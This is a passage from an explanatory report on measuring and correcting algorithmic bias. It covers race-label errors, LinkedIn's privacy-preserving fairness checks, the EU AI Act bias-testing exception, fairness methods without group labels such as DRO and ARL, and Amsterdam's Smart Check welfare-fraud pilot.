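Many organisations know the race of a few people who have volunteered it. They could use this sample to estimate how often their labels are wrong and then correct for the errors. If the errors are random, they only need to divide the measured gap by the factor in the formula. In North Carolina, this would have made the estimate worse. Mixing alone shrinks the Black–white gap to 64% of its true size, so dividing the measured $3.42 by 0.64 would give a gap of about $5.30, twice the true one.

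A useful correction also has to know whether the errors are related to the outcome. Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024), in *De-Biasing the Bias*, work this out for medical software, using probabilities of race instead of labels. For the false negative rate, the bias in one group's figure depends on two averages: ε, the error in the probabilities among patients with the condition whom the software missed, and ε′, the error among those it caught. If F is the false negative rate for all patients, F_w the estimate for the group, and s the group's share of patients with the condition, then

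bias = [F(1 − F_w)ε − F_w(1 − F)ε′] / s

Suppose F and F_w are both 30% and the group makes up 12% of patients with the condition. If the probabilities are right on average for the patients the software caught but 2 points too low for those it missed, the bias is 0.3 × 0.7 × (−0.02) / 0.12 = −0.035. The group's true rate is then 33.5%, so an audit that found no gap would have missed a gap of 3.5 points. If the probabilities were 2 points too low for both sets of patients, the two terms would cancel out.

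An auditor who can't measure ε and ε′ can choose a plausible range for each and report the range of results. Wastvedt and colleagues recommend this over reporting a single corrected number. A sample with self-reported race and medical outcomes would narrow the range if it resembles the other patients.

Xin and colleagues also describe a correction by McCartan and colleagues that uses surnames and doesn't need self-reported race. The correction assumes that surnames are unrelated to the outcome among people with the same race, location and other recorded characteristics. This would be true by design in the North Carolina data, where premiums depend only on place, age and sex. The assumption is less certain when the person making a decision sees the name, as in hiring.

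Volunteers may differ from everyone else, which is the main difficulty with using them. Suppose an estimate gives each of 1,000 people a 30% probability of being Black, and 300 of them are. If 10% of the Black people and 5% of the others answer a survey, the sample contains 30 Black people and 35 others. An analyst who adjusted the estimate to fit the sample would wrongly raise it from 30% to 46%.

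LinkedIn faces this problem on a large scale. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 6% of LinkedIn's American members have given their race in a voluntary survey. The company first tried to measure fairness on these members alone, using a model of each member's chance of responding to correct for who had answered. It rejected this approach because the corrected gaps had the right direction but unreliable sizes, and every new product would have needed its own model.

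LinkedIn now combines the survey answers with probabilities based on surname and location, and never assigns anyone a single race. To protect people who answered, it replaces about 5% of the answers with a different category chosen at random. These errors are easy to correct because they are random and their rate is known. All the calculations use encrypted data, and LinkedIn deletes the individual estimates afterwards.

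LinkedIn also uses the survey to check its estimates. Adding first names made no meaningful difference to how well the estimates matched the answers. Leaving out location improved the match slightly overall but made it worse for smaller groups, so LinkedIn kept location. Osoba and colleagues warn that members who answered differ systematically from those who didn't, so the check may not hold for the other 94%. LinkedIn hasn't yet used the answers to adjust the estimates, but lists this as future work.

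LinkedIn's published results for two ranking systems show no statistically significant racial gap in either. These results are less reassuring than they sound, partly because members whose names and addresses reveal little about their race count almost equally in every group, which shrinks any measured gap. The confidence intervals also leave out the uncertainty in the race estimates. Finally, LinkedIn treats a gap as significant only if the groups' intervals don't overlap, a strict test that can miss real differences.

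## A text autocomplete experiment: training without any group labels

LinkedIn knows the race of some of its members, but many developers have no group data at all, sometimes for legal reasons. The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, restricts the use of data that reveal people's ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs or trade union membership. In the US, the rule that stops most lenders from asking about race also covers religion, national origin and sex, as Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020) note in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*.

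People also conceal demographic information. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) mentions job applicants who hide their sex when applying to fields dominated by the other sex, and cites a finding that only 14% of teenage users share their complete profiles on Meta. Some developers prefer not to ask for this information, or don't know which groups to ask about. A speech recognizer may fail for speakers with an accent that nobody thought to list, and estimating race from names and addresses wouldn't reveal the problem.

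### The EU exception for bias testing

The EU's AI Act originally let providers, the developers of "high-risk" AI systems, use sensitive data such as ethnic origin to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since July 2026, moved this exception to a new Article 4a and widened it. It now also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and providers and users of other AI systems. The use of the data must be strictly necessary, and six conditions apply:

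- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.
- The organisation limits reuse of the data and protects them with measures such as pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
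- Its records explain why it needed the data.

In January 2026 the EU's data protection bodies had advised keeping the exception narrow and strictly necessary, according to the National Law Review. The wider exception does not require anyone to test for bias. Providers of high-risk systems will have to do so, but only from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

The exception removes a legal obstacle, but people can still decline to give the information. The fourth condition also seems to stop an organisation from giving the data to an outside auditor, and the fifth may leave it with nothing to test if a gap reappears later.

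### How a badly served group shrinks

Developers usually train a model to minimize its average loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. A group that makes up a tenth of the data has only a tenth of the weight in the average, so a model can perform badly for that group and still have a low average loss.

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied what happens when badly served users leave and the developer retrains the model on data from those who remain. Let λₖ(t) be the expected number of users from group k in round t, Rₖ their average loss, and bₖ the number of newcomers. The retention function ν gives the share of users who stay, which falls as their loss rises. Then

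λₖ(t + 1) = λₖ(t) · ν(Rₖ) + bₖ

As an invented example, suppose a speech recognizer has one adjustable setting, θ, between 0 and 1. Its error rate is θ² for speakers with accent A and (1 − θ)² for speakers with accent B. The average error is lowest when θ equals B's share of the users. Suppose also that in each round, each group loses a share of its users equal to its error rate and gains 100 newcomers.

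| Round | Users in A | Users in B | Error rate for A | Error rate for B | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 400 | 16% | 36% | 24.0% |
| 2 | 604 | 356 | 14% | 40% | 23.3% |
| 3 | 621 | 315 | 11% | 44% | 22.3% |
| 4 | 651 | 276 | 9% | 49% | 20.9% |
| 5 | 693 | 240 | 7% | 55% | 19.1% |
| 6 | 747 | 208 | 5% | 61% | 17.0% |

Speakers with accent B get worse service every round, yet the average error rate falls each time, partly because so many of them have left. A developer who watches only the average will think the product is improving.

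At a setting of 0.5, both groups would have an error rate of 25%. Group B would stay at 400 users and group A would shrink towards 400. The company would have about 850 users in round 6 instead of 955, so it might have no commercial reason to choose the fairer setting.

The problem also occurs when the groups start out equal. With 400 users in each, the setting is 0.5, but any small gap in size that arises by chance grows by about a quarter each round. Three quarters of the gap remains because three quarters of users stay, and the larger group's better service adds another half of the previous round's gap. Hashimoto and colleagues found the same instability in a simulation with two groups of 1,000 that began with similar accuracy. In most runs, one group's accuracy dropped rapidly after about 300 rounds.

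The model applies to products that people can stop using. Someone who needs welfare payments can't stop using the software when it makes mistakes, but a low average loss can still hide a badly served group.

### Protecting groups without naming them

If developers knew the groups, they could minimize the model's loss on whichever group was worst off. This follows the philosopher John Rawls, who judged inequalities by how well the worst-off fare. Unlike most group fairness metrics, which require equal rates, this goal allows a gap between groups as long as closing it wouldn't help the worst-off one.

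Hashimoto and colleagues pursue this goal without group labels by using distributionally robust optimization (DRO). Give each record i a weight wᵢ that is zero or more, with an average weight of 1. The distance between the reweighted data and the original is the average of (wᵢ − 1)². If ℓᵢ is the loss on record i, the robust loss is

the largest possible average of wᵢℓᵢ, over all weights with distance at most r

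DRO trains the model to minimize this instead of the ordinary average. To see why it protects unnamed groups, take any group with a share α of the data. Giving its members a weight of 1/α and everyone else zero turns the weighted average into that group's own average loss. The distance of this reweighting is

α(1/α − 1)² + (1 − α)(0 − 1)² = 1/α − 1

For a group with a fifth of the data, the weights are 5 and 0 and the distance is 4. If r is at least 4, the robust loss takes this reweighting into account, so the group's average loss can't be higher than the robust loss. The same is true of every other group with at least a fifth of the data. Hashimoto and colleagues use a distance of (1/α − 1)², which is 16 here. That also works, but for groups smaller than half the population it is larger than necessary, which makes training more cautious.

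In the speech example, if the developer wants to protect any group that makes up at least 40% of users, the robust loss is the larger of the two groups' error rates. This loss is lowest at a setting of 0.5, so DRO finds the fairer setting without data on anyone's accent. The average error rate in the first round rises only from 24% to 25%.

In practice, the developer chooses a threshold η and minimizes the average of

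[max(0, ℓᵢ − η)]²

Records with a loss below the threshold η have no effect on training. A record whose loss exceeds η by 0.4 counts four times as much as one whose loss exceeds it by 0.2.

The guarantee is most useful when people in the same group have similar losses, as in the speech example. Suppose instead that a classifier is wrong about 10% of people and the mistakes are spread evenly, so every real group has an error rate of 10%. At a distance of 4, the worst reweighting gives each mistake a weight of 7, which makes the robust loss 70%. This guarantees that no group containing at least a fifth of people has an error rate above 70%, which is not very informative when every real group's rate is 10%.

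### The autocomplete experiment

Hashimoto and colleagues tested DRO on software that suggests the next word as someone types. They trained it on 366,361 tweets in what they call African-American English and Standard American English. The division came from earlier research that estimated the demographic group of each tweet's writer.

The researchers made five training sets, in which 10%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 90% of the tweets were in African-American English. They trained a simple model on each set twice, once with ordinary training and once with DRO, which gave ten systems. They then hired 1,000 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person used one system to retype ten tweets in one dialect with a mouse and an on-screen keyboard, and 50 people tested each combination of system and dialect.

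Afterwards, people rated how happy they were with the task from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use the suggestions in their own writing. The researchers counted a "yes" as retention. They estimated satisfaction and retention for dialect mixtures between the five they had tested, then used the retention model to simulate how the user groups would change over time.

For African-American English, DRO raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention from 70% to 85%. Both fell slightly for Standard American English. The effect of higher retention accumulates over rounds. With 100 newcomers per round, a group settles at about 333 users if retention is 70% and about 667 if it is 85%.

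The experiment is good evidence that DRO can make software more useful for a minority dialect without dialect labels. It is much weaker evidence about users leaving, because participants had no chance to leave over time. They were retyping assigned tweets and didn't necessarily speak the dialect, and people who say they would use a product don't always do so. The satisfaction question also covered the whole task, including the awkward keyboard.

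The researchers were surprised that the minority group was more satisfied than the majority under DRO. Participants' comments suggested that they valued help with slang more than help with common words. The benefit may therefore depend partly on what people want from autocomplete, and might be smaller for other products.

### When the worst-off records aren't a social group

DRO gives more weight to records with high losses, but a high loss can also come from a wrong label or a very unusual case. Traditional robust statistics instead gives such records less weight. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey that in classification the "least advantaged group" may simply be a collection of misclassified people. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge this problem and consider their method unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions, where the groups it protects may differ from those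 that have faced discrimination.

Lahoti and colleagues respond by limiting which records can receive extra weight. In their method, adversarially reweighted learning (ARL), a learner predicts the outcome while a second model, the adversary, predicts where the learner's losses are high. The adversary sees each person's other characteristics, xᵢ, and their outcome, yᵢ, but not the loss on their individual record. If f is the adversary's output and n the number of records, each record's weight is

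λᵢ = 1 + n · f(xᵢ, yᵢ) / Σf(xⱼ, yⱼ)

The learner trains on the weighted records, the adversary updates the weights, and the cycle repeats. Every record keeps a weight of at least 1. A simple adversary can't easily single out random mistakes in the data, because they have little in common, but it may be able to find people from an unrecorded group if they share a neighbourhood or occupation. Using a simple adversary is similar to Kearns and colleagues' restriction to simple subgroups. A more complex adversary could find smaller groups, but it could also learn to pick out the mistakes.

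Lahoti and colleagues removed race and sex from three datasets, trained on the remaining features, and used race and sex only to evaluate the results. The table shows the worst-off group's AUROC, the measure of ranking accuracy also used in the Boston hospital study.

| | Ordinary training | DRO | DRO tuned for overall AUROC | ARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.867 | 0.843 | 0.869 | 0.881 |
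| Law school | 0.790 | 0.638 | 0.683 | 0.798 |
| COMPAS reoffending | 0.674 | 0.572 | 0.616 | 0.658 |

ARL did better than DRO on all three datasets. Compared with ordinary training, it did slightly better on the income and law school data and slightly worse on COMPAS. Lahoti and colleagues suspect that COMPAS's outcome labels contain many errors. They also found that they could predict race from the other data with only 61% accuracy in COMPAS, compared with 90% in the income data and 94% in the law school data. These figures probably overstate how well the data reveal race, because guessing "white" for everyone is usually right when most people are white.

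Some of ARL's improvement may be unrelated to groups and come instead from correcting an imbalance between outcomes. Only 23% of people in the income data had the higher income, and ARL gave them extra weight even when the learner classified them correctly.

To test the effect of wrong labels, Lahoti and colleagues flipped a random share of the outcomes in the income data. DRO, set to protect groups of at least 20%, did about as well as ARL for women until more than 20% of the labels were wrong, and then did much worse. ARL also got worse as errors increased. Restricting the adversary therefore helped in this test only when more than 20% of the labels were wrong.

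Another response is to describe likely outliers in advance. *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Outlier Resilience* (2025) presents a version of DRO for data held at several sites. On the income data, the method gave less influence to people whose capital gains suggested a high income but who were not labeled as high earners. It had the highest accuracy of the methods tested for every racial group. But the developer must know what a bad record looks like. If the unusual records are correct and common in one group, the method reduces that group's influence.

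### Checking success still takes group data

Lahoti and colleagues could show that ARL helped because their datasets included race and sex. They acknowledge that a developer without such data would find it hard to tell whether the method had worked. They do not claim that ARL will help a group if the other data contain no information about that group.

Group labels can still influence a model indirectly if developers leave them out of training but use them to choose settings or decide when to stop training. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) therefore marks these uses separately in a comparison. Lahoti and colleagues avoided this influence by choosing settings based on overall performance.

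Even a method trained with group labels needs checking on new data. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that training for the worst-off known group should give minorities a low loss on the training data, but doesn't guarantee them high accuracy on new data.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Some newer methods create their own groups. Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025), in *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, train one model to divide people into groups and a separate classifier for each group. The method aims to meet two conditions:

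- Each group's classifier makes no more errors on that group than a single classifier for everyone would.
- No other group's classifier would make fewer errors on it.

Cai and colleagues report that this can beat methods that use people's protected attributes. But the conditions apply to the groups the algorithm creates, which needn't match any social group. Suppose one of these groups contains 90 white and 10 Black people, and its classifier cuts errors from 20 to 15. The conditions can hold even if errors for the Black members rise from two to five.

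Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity*, also let the algorithm find groups, but they give it protected attributes. Their neural network version uses these attributes to weight several prediction models, which don't take the attributes as direct inputs. It improved results for the worst-off groups on three real datasets. It suits developers who have data on protected attributes but aren't allowed to base predictions directly on them, but it doesn't help developers who lack that data.

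*Grad2Fair* (2026) describes a method for reducing bias without group labels in models trained on networks, such as those linking friends. The method uses gradients, which show how to adjust the model during training. The paper reports much fairer results than FairGKD, an earlier method that also works without group labels.

Labeling a small share of the data can still reduce bias. *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment*, which compresses large training sets, tests its method with labels for only 5% to 75% of the images. The method groups similar images into clusters and gives each cluster its most common known label. Accuracy and fairness declined as labels became scarcer, but even at 5% the results were less biased than those of ordinary compression. Shkabrii and colleagues checked their own method by shuffling the sex labels at random. The benefit disappeared,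 which shows that it had come from the labels and not from another feature of the training.

### What an audit with missing data should disclose

Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, used American census survey data to simulate audits that choose among five training methods. Hiding some or all of the race and sex labels changed the recommended method in 37% of cases. That figure means little on its own, because rerunning an audit with complete labels and a different random seed changed the recommendation in 54% of cases. The reruns also used different samples of people, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of missing labels.

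With no labels, the recommendation changed in 60% of cases. That figure was inflated because without labels some of the methods produced identical models under different names. Counting those as one reduced it to 44%.

The audits also found a loss of accuracy that a report of smaller gaps could hide. Setting separate cutoffs by group, as Hardt and colleagues proposed, reduced the gap in error rates between intersectional groups by 8.7 percentage points, but it lowered accuracy by 13.3 points both overall and for the worst-off intersectional group. The method mainly made predictions worse for everyone, which Tomar calls levelling down.

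Tomar therefore proposes nine disclosures:

| Question | What the audit should report |
|---|---|
| What did it compare? | All the methods considered; the rule for choosing one; which methods gave identical predictions |
| How reliable is the comparison? | How much the results change in a rerun with complete labels; how many labels are missing; whether some groups lack them more often |
| Who bears the cost? | Gaps between intersectional groups; accuracy for the worst-off group and overall; which group is worst off and how often that changes between runs |

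New York's hiring law already requires some of this, including the number of people whose group is unknown. Tomar argues that the disclosures add little burden because they need no demographic data beyond what an institution already holds. But the simulation hid labels only from the training methods. The auditor still had everyone's race and sex when choosing a method and measuring the results. A real organisation with no labels could describe its methods and say how much data was missing, but it couldn't do the rerun with complete labels or find out who is made worse off without group data for at least a sample of the people affected.

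## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model: a correction that did not survive use

Unlike the developers in the previous section, Amsterdam had group data. The city knew applicants' sex and nationality and used this information to find and correct a bias in Smart Check, a model for picking out welfare applications that might contain errors. The correction worked in testing, but when the city tried the model on new applications in 2023, the model was biased in the opposite direction.

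The city had reason to be careful. In an earlier scandal over childcare benefits, the Dutch government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the cabinet resigned in 2021. Amsterdam's investigators can demand an applicant's bank statements and make unannounced home visits. More than half of their investigations of welfare applications find nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted Smart Check to lead to fewer investigations, with a larger share of them finding problems.

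### What the model learned from

Smart Check scored each application on 15 features, including the applicant's assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postal codes. It chose a type of model that lets staff see how much each feature adds to a score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the enforcement department. One employee there would check whether the flag made sense, another would investigate, and a third person elsewhere would make the final decision, according to the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*.

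The model was trained on about 3,400 past investigations to predict whether staff had judged a case "investigation-worthy". The city admitted to Lighthouse Reports that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation. The training cases were also very different from the people the model would score. More than half of them had the label, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of benefit recipients.

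Data protection law kept the city from handing over individual records. As Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes, the journalists sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned the totals. The city could not reproduce its original split between training and test data, and some results differ slightly from those in its own bias report, but the main findings agree.

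### The first test

The city judged fairness by the share of all people in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It thought that comparing the share of flags that were wrong would measure the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups.

For the first test, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The city also measured its caseworkers in the same way, which organisations rarely do before they replace people with software. The table shows which groups had more wrong flags.

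| | Nationality | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Corrected model, in testing | About equal | Men |
| Corrected model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The original model's strongest bias was against people with non-Western nationalities, who were almost twice as likely as people with Western nationalities to be wrongly flagged.

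### Reweighting the training data

The city corrected the model by changing how much each training case counted. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the other cases, it did the reverse.

An invented example shows how this works. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 people from each group, and staff labelled 600 non-Western and 470 Western cases as investigation-worthy. The overall share is 53.5%. A simple version of the method chooses weights that give both groups this share:

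| | Non-Western | Western |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of an investigation-worthy case | 53.5 / 60 = 0.89 | 53.5 / 47 = 1.14 |
| Weight of any other case | 46.5 / 40 = 1.16 | 46.5 / 53 = 0.88 |

After weighting, nationality no longer helps predict the label, so the trained model is less likely to rely on proxies for nationality. In Amsterdam's tests, weighting nearly removed the gap in wrong flags between Western and non-Western applicants.

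The correction made the model less fair by another measure, the share of flags that were wrong. Under the original model, this share was 39.6% for Dutch applicants and 33.3% for non-Dutch applicants. Lighthouse Reports found that the gap grew substantially after reweighting, as one would expect from the conflict between fairness metrics. If the base rates really do differ, a model trained as if they were equal will underestimate risk in one group and overestimate it in the other.

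*Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) measured a similar harm in six types of classifier. Reweighting reduced the false negative rate in groups with low base rates but raised it by 3.9 to 6.2 percentage points in groups with higher base rates. The harm was worst in smaller groups and in groups with many true cases just above the cutoff, which a small drop in score turns into false negatives. A false negative in disease screening would be a patient who goes untreated, and in Amsterdam it would be a faulty application that goes undetected, which can leave the recipient with a debt to the city later.

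The original model gave full-time parents a higher false positive rate than people without children, and correcting for nationality also widened this difference. The city hadn't noticed, because its bias analysis didn't look at whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned officials about this kind of problem, saying that a model corrected for migration background could still treat migrant women unfairly, or migrant women in certain postal codes.

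### The pilot

The city used the corrected model on incoming applications from June to August 2023, according to Lighthouse Reports (the Algorithm Register gives April to July). This time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men.

In the pilot, the model also flagged more applications than caseworkers did and was no better at finding the ones that deserved investigation, although internal tests had shown a 20% improvement in accuracy over caseworkers. In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, told the council that he was stopping the pilot. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for advice from Deloitte.

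The model assessed nearly 1,600 applications during the pilot, but that total alone does not show whether the reversal exceeds chance. Suppose half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. The difference would be 1.4 standard errors, and one at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men and 24.4% of the women instead, the difference would be 2.1 standard errors, which is just significant by the usual standard. A proper test needs the confusion matrix for each group, which Lighthouse Reports has published online with its code.

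The pilot was probably too small to show whether the model was discriminating. If the rate among men was 10%, an auditor would need about 3,200 applicants of each sex for an 80% chance of detecting a rate 22% higher among women. At the pilot's pace, reaching that number would take about a year. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted another 12 months of testing. He told the journalists that the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating. That uncertainty was a sound reason to stop using the model on real applicants, even if the evidence of discrimination was weak.

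### How the chosen metric depends on the base rate

Even a large pilot might have given different results from the earlier tests, because the city's metric depends on how many applications in each group really do deserve investigation. With the abbreviations from the report's first section,

FP / total = [FP / (FP + TN)] · [(FP + TN) / total] = FPR · (1 − base rate)

The false positive rate describes how the model treats people whose applications are sound. The metric's other factor is the share of such people in the group, which the model doesn't control. If that share changes, the metric changes too, even if the model treats every kind of applicant as before.

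Lighthouse Reports published enough figures about the original model to calculate the effect. For each group, the share wrongly flagged divided by the false positive rate equals 1 minus the base rate. This gives base rates of 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for the others, similar to the training data. The last two columns show what would happen if both base rates fell to 7% and the model's true and false positive rates did not change.

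| | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Dutch at 7% | Non-Dutch at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 47% | 60% | 7% | 7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| True positive rate | 44.4% | 59.2% | 44.4% | 59.2% |
| Wrongly flagged, share of whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% | 24.0% | 40.8% |
| Selection rate | 34.6% | 53.0% | 27.2% | 45.0% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 66.7% | 11.4% | 9.2% |

The gap on the city's metric grows from 4 percentage points to about 17. The higher base rate among non-Dutch applicants had hidden most of the difference in false positive rates, because a smaller share of them had sound applications that the model could wrongly flag.

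The 7% is only illustrative, because it is the share of recipients whom caseworkers flagged, and the true base rate could be higher or lower. The exact value makes little difference to the gap. The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and advocates that advised the city, put the share of fraudulent applications at around 3%, and at that base rate the gap would be 17.5 points.

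### Why this does not explain the reversal

A fall in base rates would have made the original model look worse for non-Dutch applicants, so it doesn't easily explain why the corrected model was worse for Dutch ones in the pilot. Taking the correction into account doesn't solve this. Suppose reweighting had made the city's metric exactly equal by lowering the false positive rate for non-Dutch applicants to 34%. If both base rates then fell to 7%, the model would wrongly flag 31.6% of all non-Dutch applicants and 24% of Dutch ones, so the old bias would partly return rather than reverse.

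Unequal base rates could produce a reversal only if the difference was large. With a base rate of 7% among Dutch applicants, the rate among non-Dutch applicants would have to be above 29%. If both base rates were low, the city's metric would be almost the same as the false positive rate, so the false positive rates must have reversed. Either the model was treating people with sound applications differently, investigators were judging soundness differently, or the gap was partly chance.

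Lighthouse Reports thinks the cutoff was too low for a population with so few problem cases. That would explain why the model flagged so many people, and the city could have fixed it by raising the cutoff. The change in the direction of the bias is harder to explain, especially for sex. The city had never tried to correct the gap between men and women, and in testing the reweighted model still wrongly flagged men more often. An overcorrection for nationality therefore can't be the whole explanation.

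### Biased selection and biased labels

The training data could explain the original bias. People entered those data because a caseworker had found them suspicious, and caseworkers wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often. Suppose 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 non-Dutch people apply, and 70 applications in each group have a real problem. Caseworkers send all 140 of these to investigators, together with 80 sound applications from Dutch people and 47 from others. Among the cases investigated, the share with a problem is then

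Dutch: 70 / 150 = 47%

non-Dutch: 70 / 117 = 60%

The published figures imply these base rates, but in this example both groups are equally likely to have a problem. A model trained on the investigated cases would learn to associate features common among non-Dutch people with problems. The caseworkers' excessive suspicion of Dutch applicants would therefore have biased the model against non-Dutch applicants.

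Errors in the labels are harder to find. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of groups A and B, and 100 applications in each group contain serious errors. Investigators are more suspicious of group B, so they also label 50 of its sound applications as investigation-worthy. A model that reproduces these labels perfectly will flag 100 people in A and 150 in B. Judged by the labels, it satisfies equalized odds and has a false positive rate of zero in both groups. But it wrongly flags 50 of the 900 people in B with sound applications, or 5.6%, and nobody in A. Comparisons that take the labels as correct cannot reveal this, however large the sample.

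Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam's Civic AI Lab, which the city says it consulted, warned the journalists that if caseworkers had made more mistakes about one ethnic group, the model could learn that the group commits more fraud.

Biased labels might also have contributed to the pilot's results. The groups with more wrong flags in the pilot, Dutch people and women, were the same ones that caseworkers had wrongly flagged more often. In both cases, city staff decided whether a flag had been right. If they cleared Dutch applicants and women more readily than others with similar applications, those two groups would seem to have more wrong flags no matter who or what had flagged them. However, the original model's results don't fit this explanation easily, since staff checked those flags too.

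Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a draft letter to the city council from 2024, announces a trial that adds random checks to those prompted by suspicion, to see whether bias plays a role in enforcement. Random checks would show how common problems are in each group, as the random tax audits did in the United States. They would also find problems among people nobody had flagged, which an auditor needs to know about to calculate a false positive rate accurately. Random checks wouldn't correct an investigator's bias in judging a case. For that, a second investigator could judge the same file without seeing the applicant's name or nationality.

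The work has gone back to caseworkers. The city had measured their bias but made no systematic attempt to correct it. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, finds that difficult, and points out that returning to the old, biased process is also a decision.

### Metrics that survive a change in base rates

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, work out which fairness metrics stay the same when base rates change within groups. They assume that people in the same group with the same true outcome keep the same mix of features. This would hold in Amsterdam if Dutch people with sound applications had the same mix of features, such as assets and past benefits, in 2023 as in the training data, and likewise for the other three combinations of group and outcome.

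Under this assumption, each group's true and false positive rates can't change, because each is an average over people with the same group and outcome. A model that satisfies equalized odds before the shift will therefore satisfy it afterwards. The selection rate does change, because

selection rate = base rate · TPR + (1 − base rate) · FPR

The second term is Amsterdam's metric. When a group's base rate changes, its selection rate changes by that amount multiplied by TPR − FPR. Statistical parity still holds only if this product is the same for both groups, or if the model is useless, with equal true and false positive rates. According to a remark in the paper, parity also holds if both base rates change in the same proportion, but that is true only when the groups' false positive rates are equal.

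Precision is more sensitive still. Rearranging Chouldechova's identity from the report's first section gives

precision / (1 − precision) = [base rate / (1 − base rate)] · (TPR / FPR)

Precision therefore stays equal only if the odds of the outcome change by the same factor in both groups. In the Amsterdam figures, a flag on a non-Dutch applicant is initially more likely to be right than one on a Dutch applicant, but less likely once both base rates fall to 7%.

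Calibrated scores also go wrong when base rates change, but they are easy to correct if the new base rate is known:

new odds = old odds · (new base odds / old base odds)

Suppose a model's scores were calibrated on data with a base rate of 50%, and the city then applies the model to a population with a base rate of 7%. A score of 0.56, Amsterdam's cutoff, would mean a risk of only 8.7%. To flag only people with a risk above 56%, the city would have to raise the cutoff to 0.94.

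Asiaee and Aryan turn this correction into a method for restoring statistical parity without waiting for new outcomes. An organisation estimates each group's new base rate from the features of recent applicants, corrects the scores, and sets a separate cutoff for each group. In one test on census income data, the gap in selection rates fell from 18.9 percentage points to 1.3, while accuracy fell from 84.6% to 82.1%.

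Most of the benefit seems to come from the separate cutoffs. On simulated data, the gap in selection rates was 10.6 points with no adjustment, 2.3 with separate cutoffs on the uncorrected scores, and 2.0 with the full method. Equalizing selection rates also widened the gap in error rates from 2.9 points to about 15. A city would probably find it hard to defend setting one cutoff for Dutch applicants and another for everyone else.

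The tests support the formulas, but they can't show how often the assumption holds, because Asiaee and Aryan resampled the data to make it true. The assumption may well have been false in Amsterdam. Sound applications that a caseworker already found suspicious probably differ from sound applications in general, so a false positive rate measured on past investigations may not apply to everyone who applies.

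### Audits that allow for other kinds of shift

An auditor who has each group's true and false positive rates can recalculate any of these metrics for a range of plausible base rates, as in the table above. This takes a few minutes and would have shown Amsterdam that its metric depended heavily on the training data. The recalculation doesn't help if the applicants' features also change.

Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, propose an audit for that case. When they tested the same trained model on different samples of 1,000 records, the measured gap varied widely on some datasets. Their audit therefore replaces the gap in one sample with the largest gap in any population close to that sample.

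They define closeness by the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far people's features would have to move to turn one population into another. The auditor chooses a maximum distance δ and a tolerance ε. The model passes if the fairness gap is at most ε in every population within distance δ of the sample.

The strictest version limits how far any one person's features can move. Suppose a model flags 200 of 1,000 sound applications in each of two groups, so the false positive rates are equal. If changes of size δ could push 30 more people in group A above the cutoff and 40 people in group B below it, the rates could become 23% and 16%, a gap of 7 points. If the opposite changes could produce a gap of at most 5 points, the worst case is 7 points. An auditor who tolerates a gap of up to 5 points would fail this model, even though its rates are equal on the sample. The test identifies models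 that look fair only because many people are just on one side of the cutoff.

If δ is too small, the audit adds little to an ordinary one. If δ is too large, the audit includes populations that no city will ever have, and few useful models will pass.

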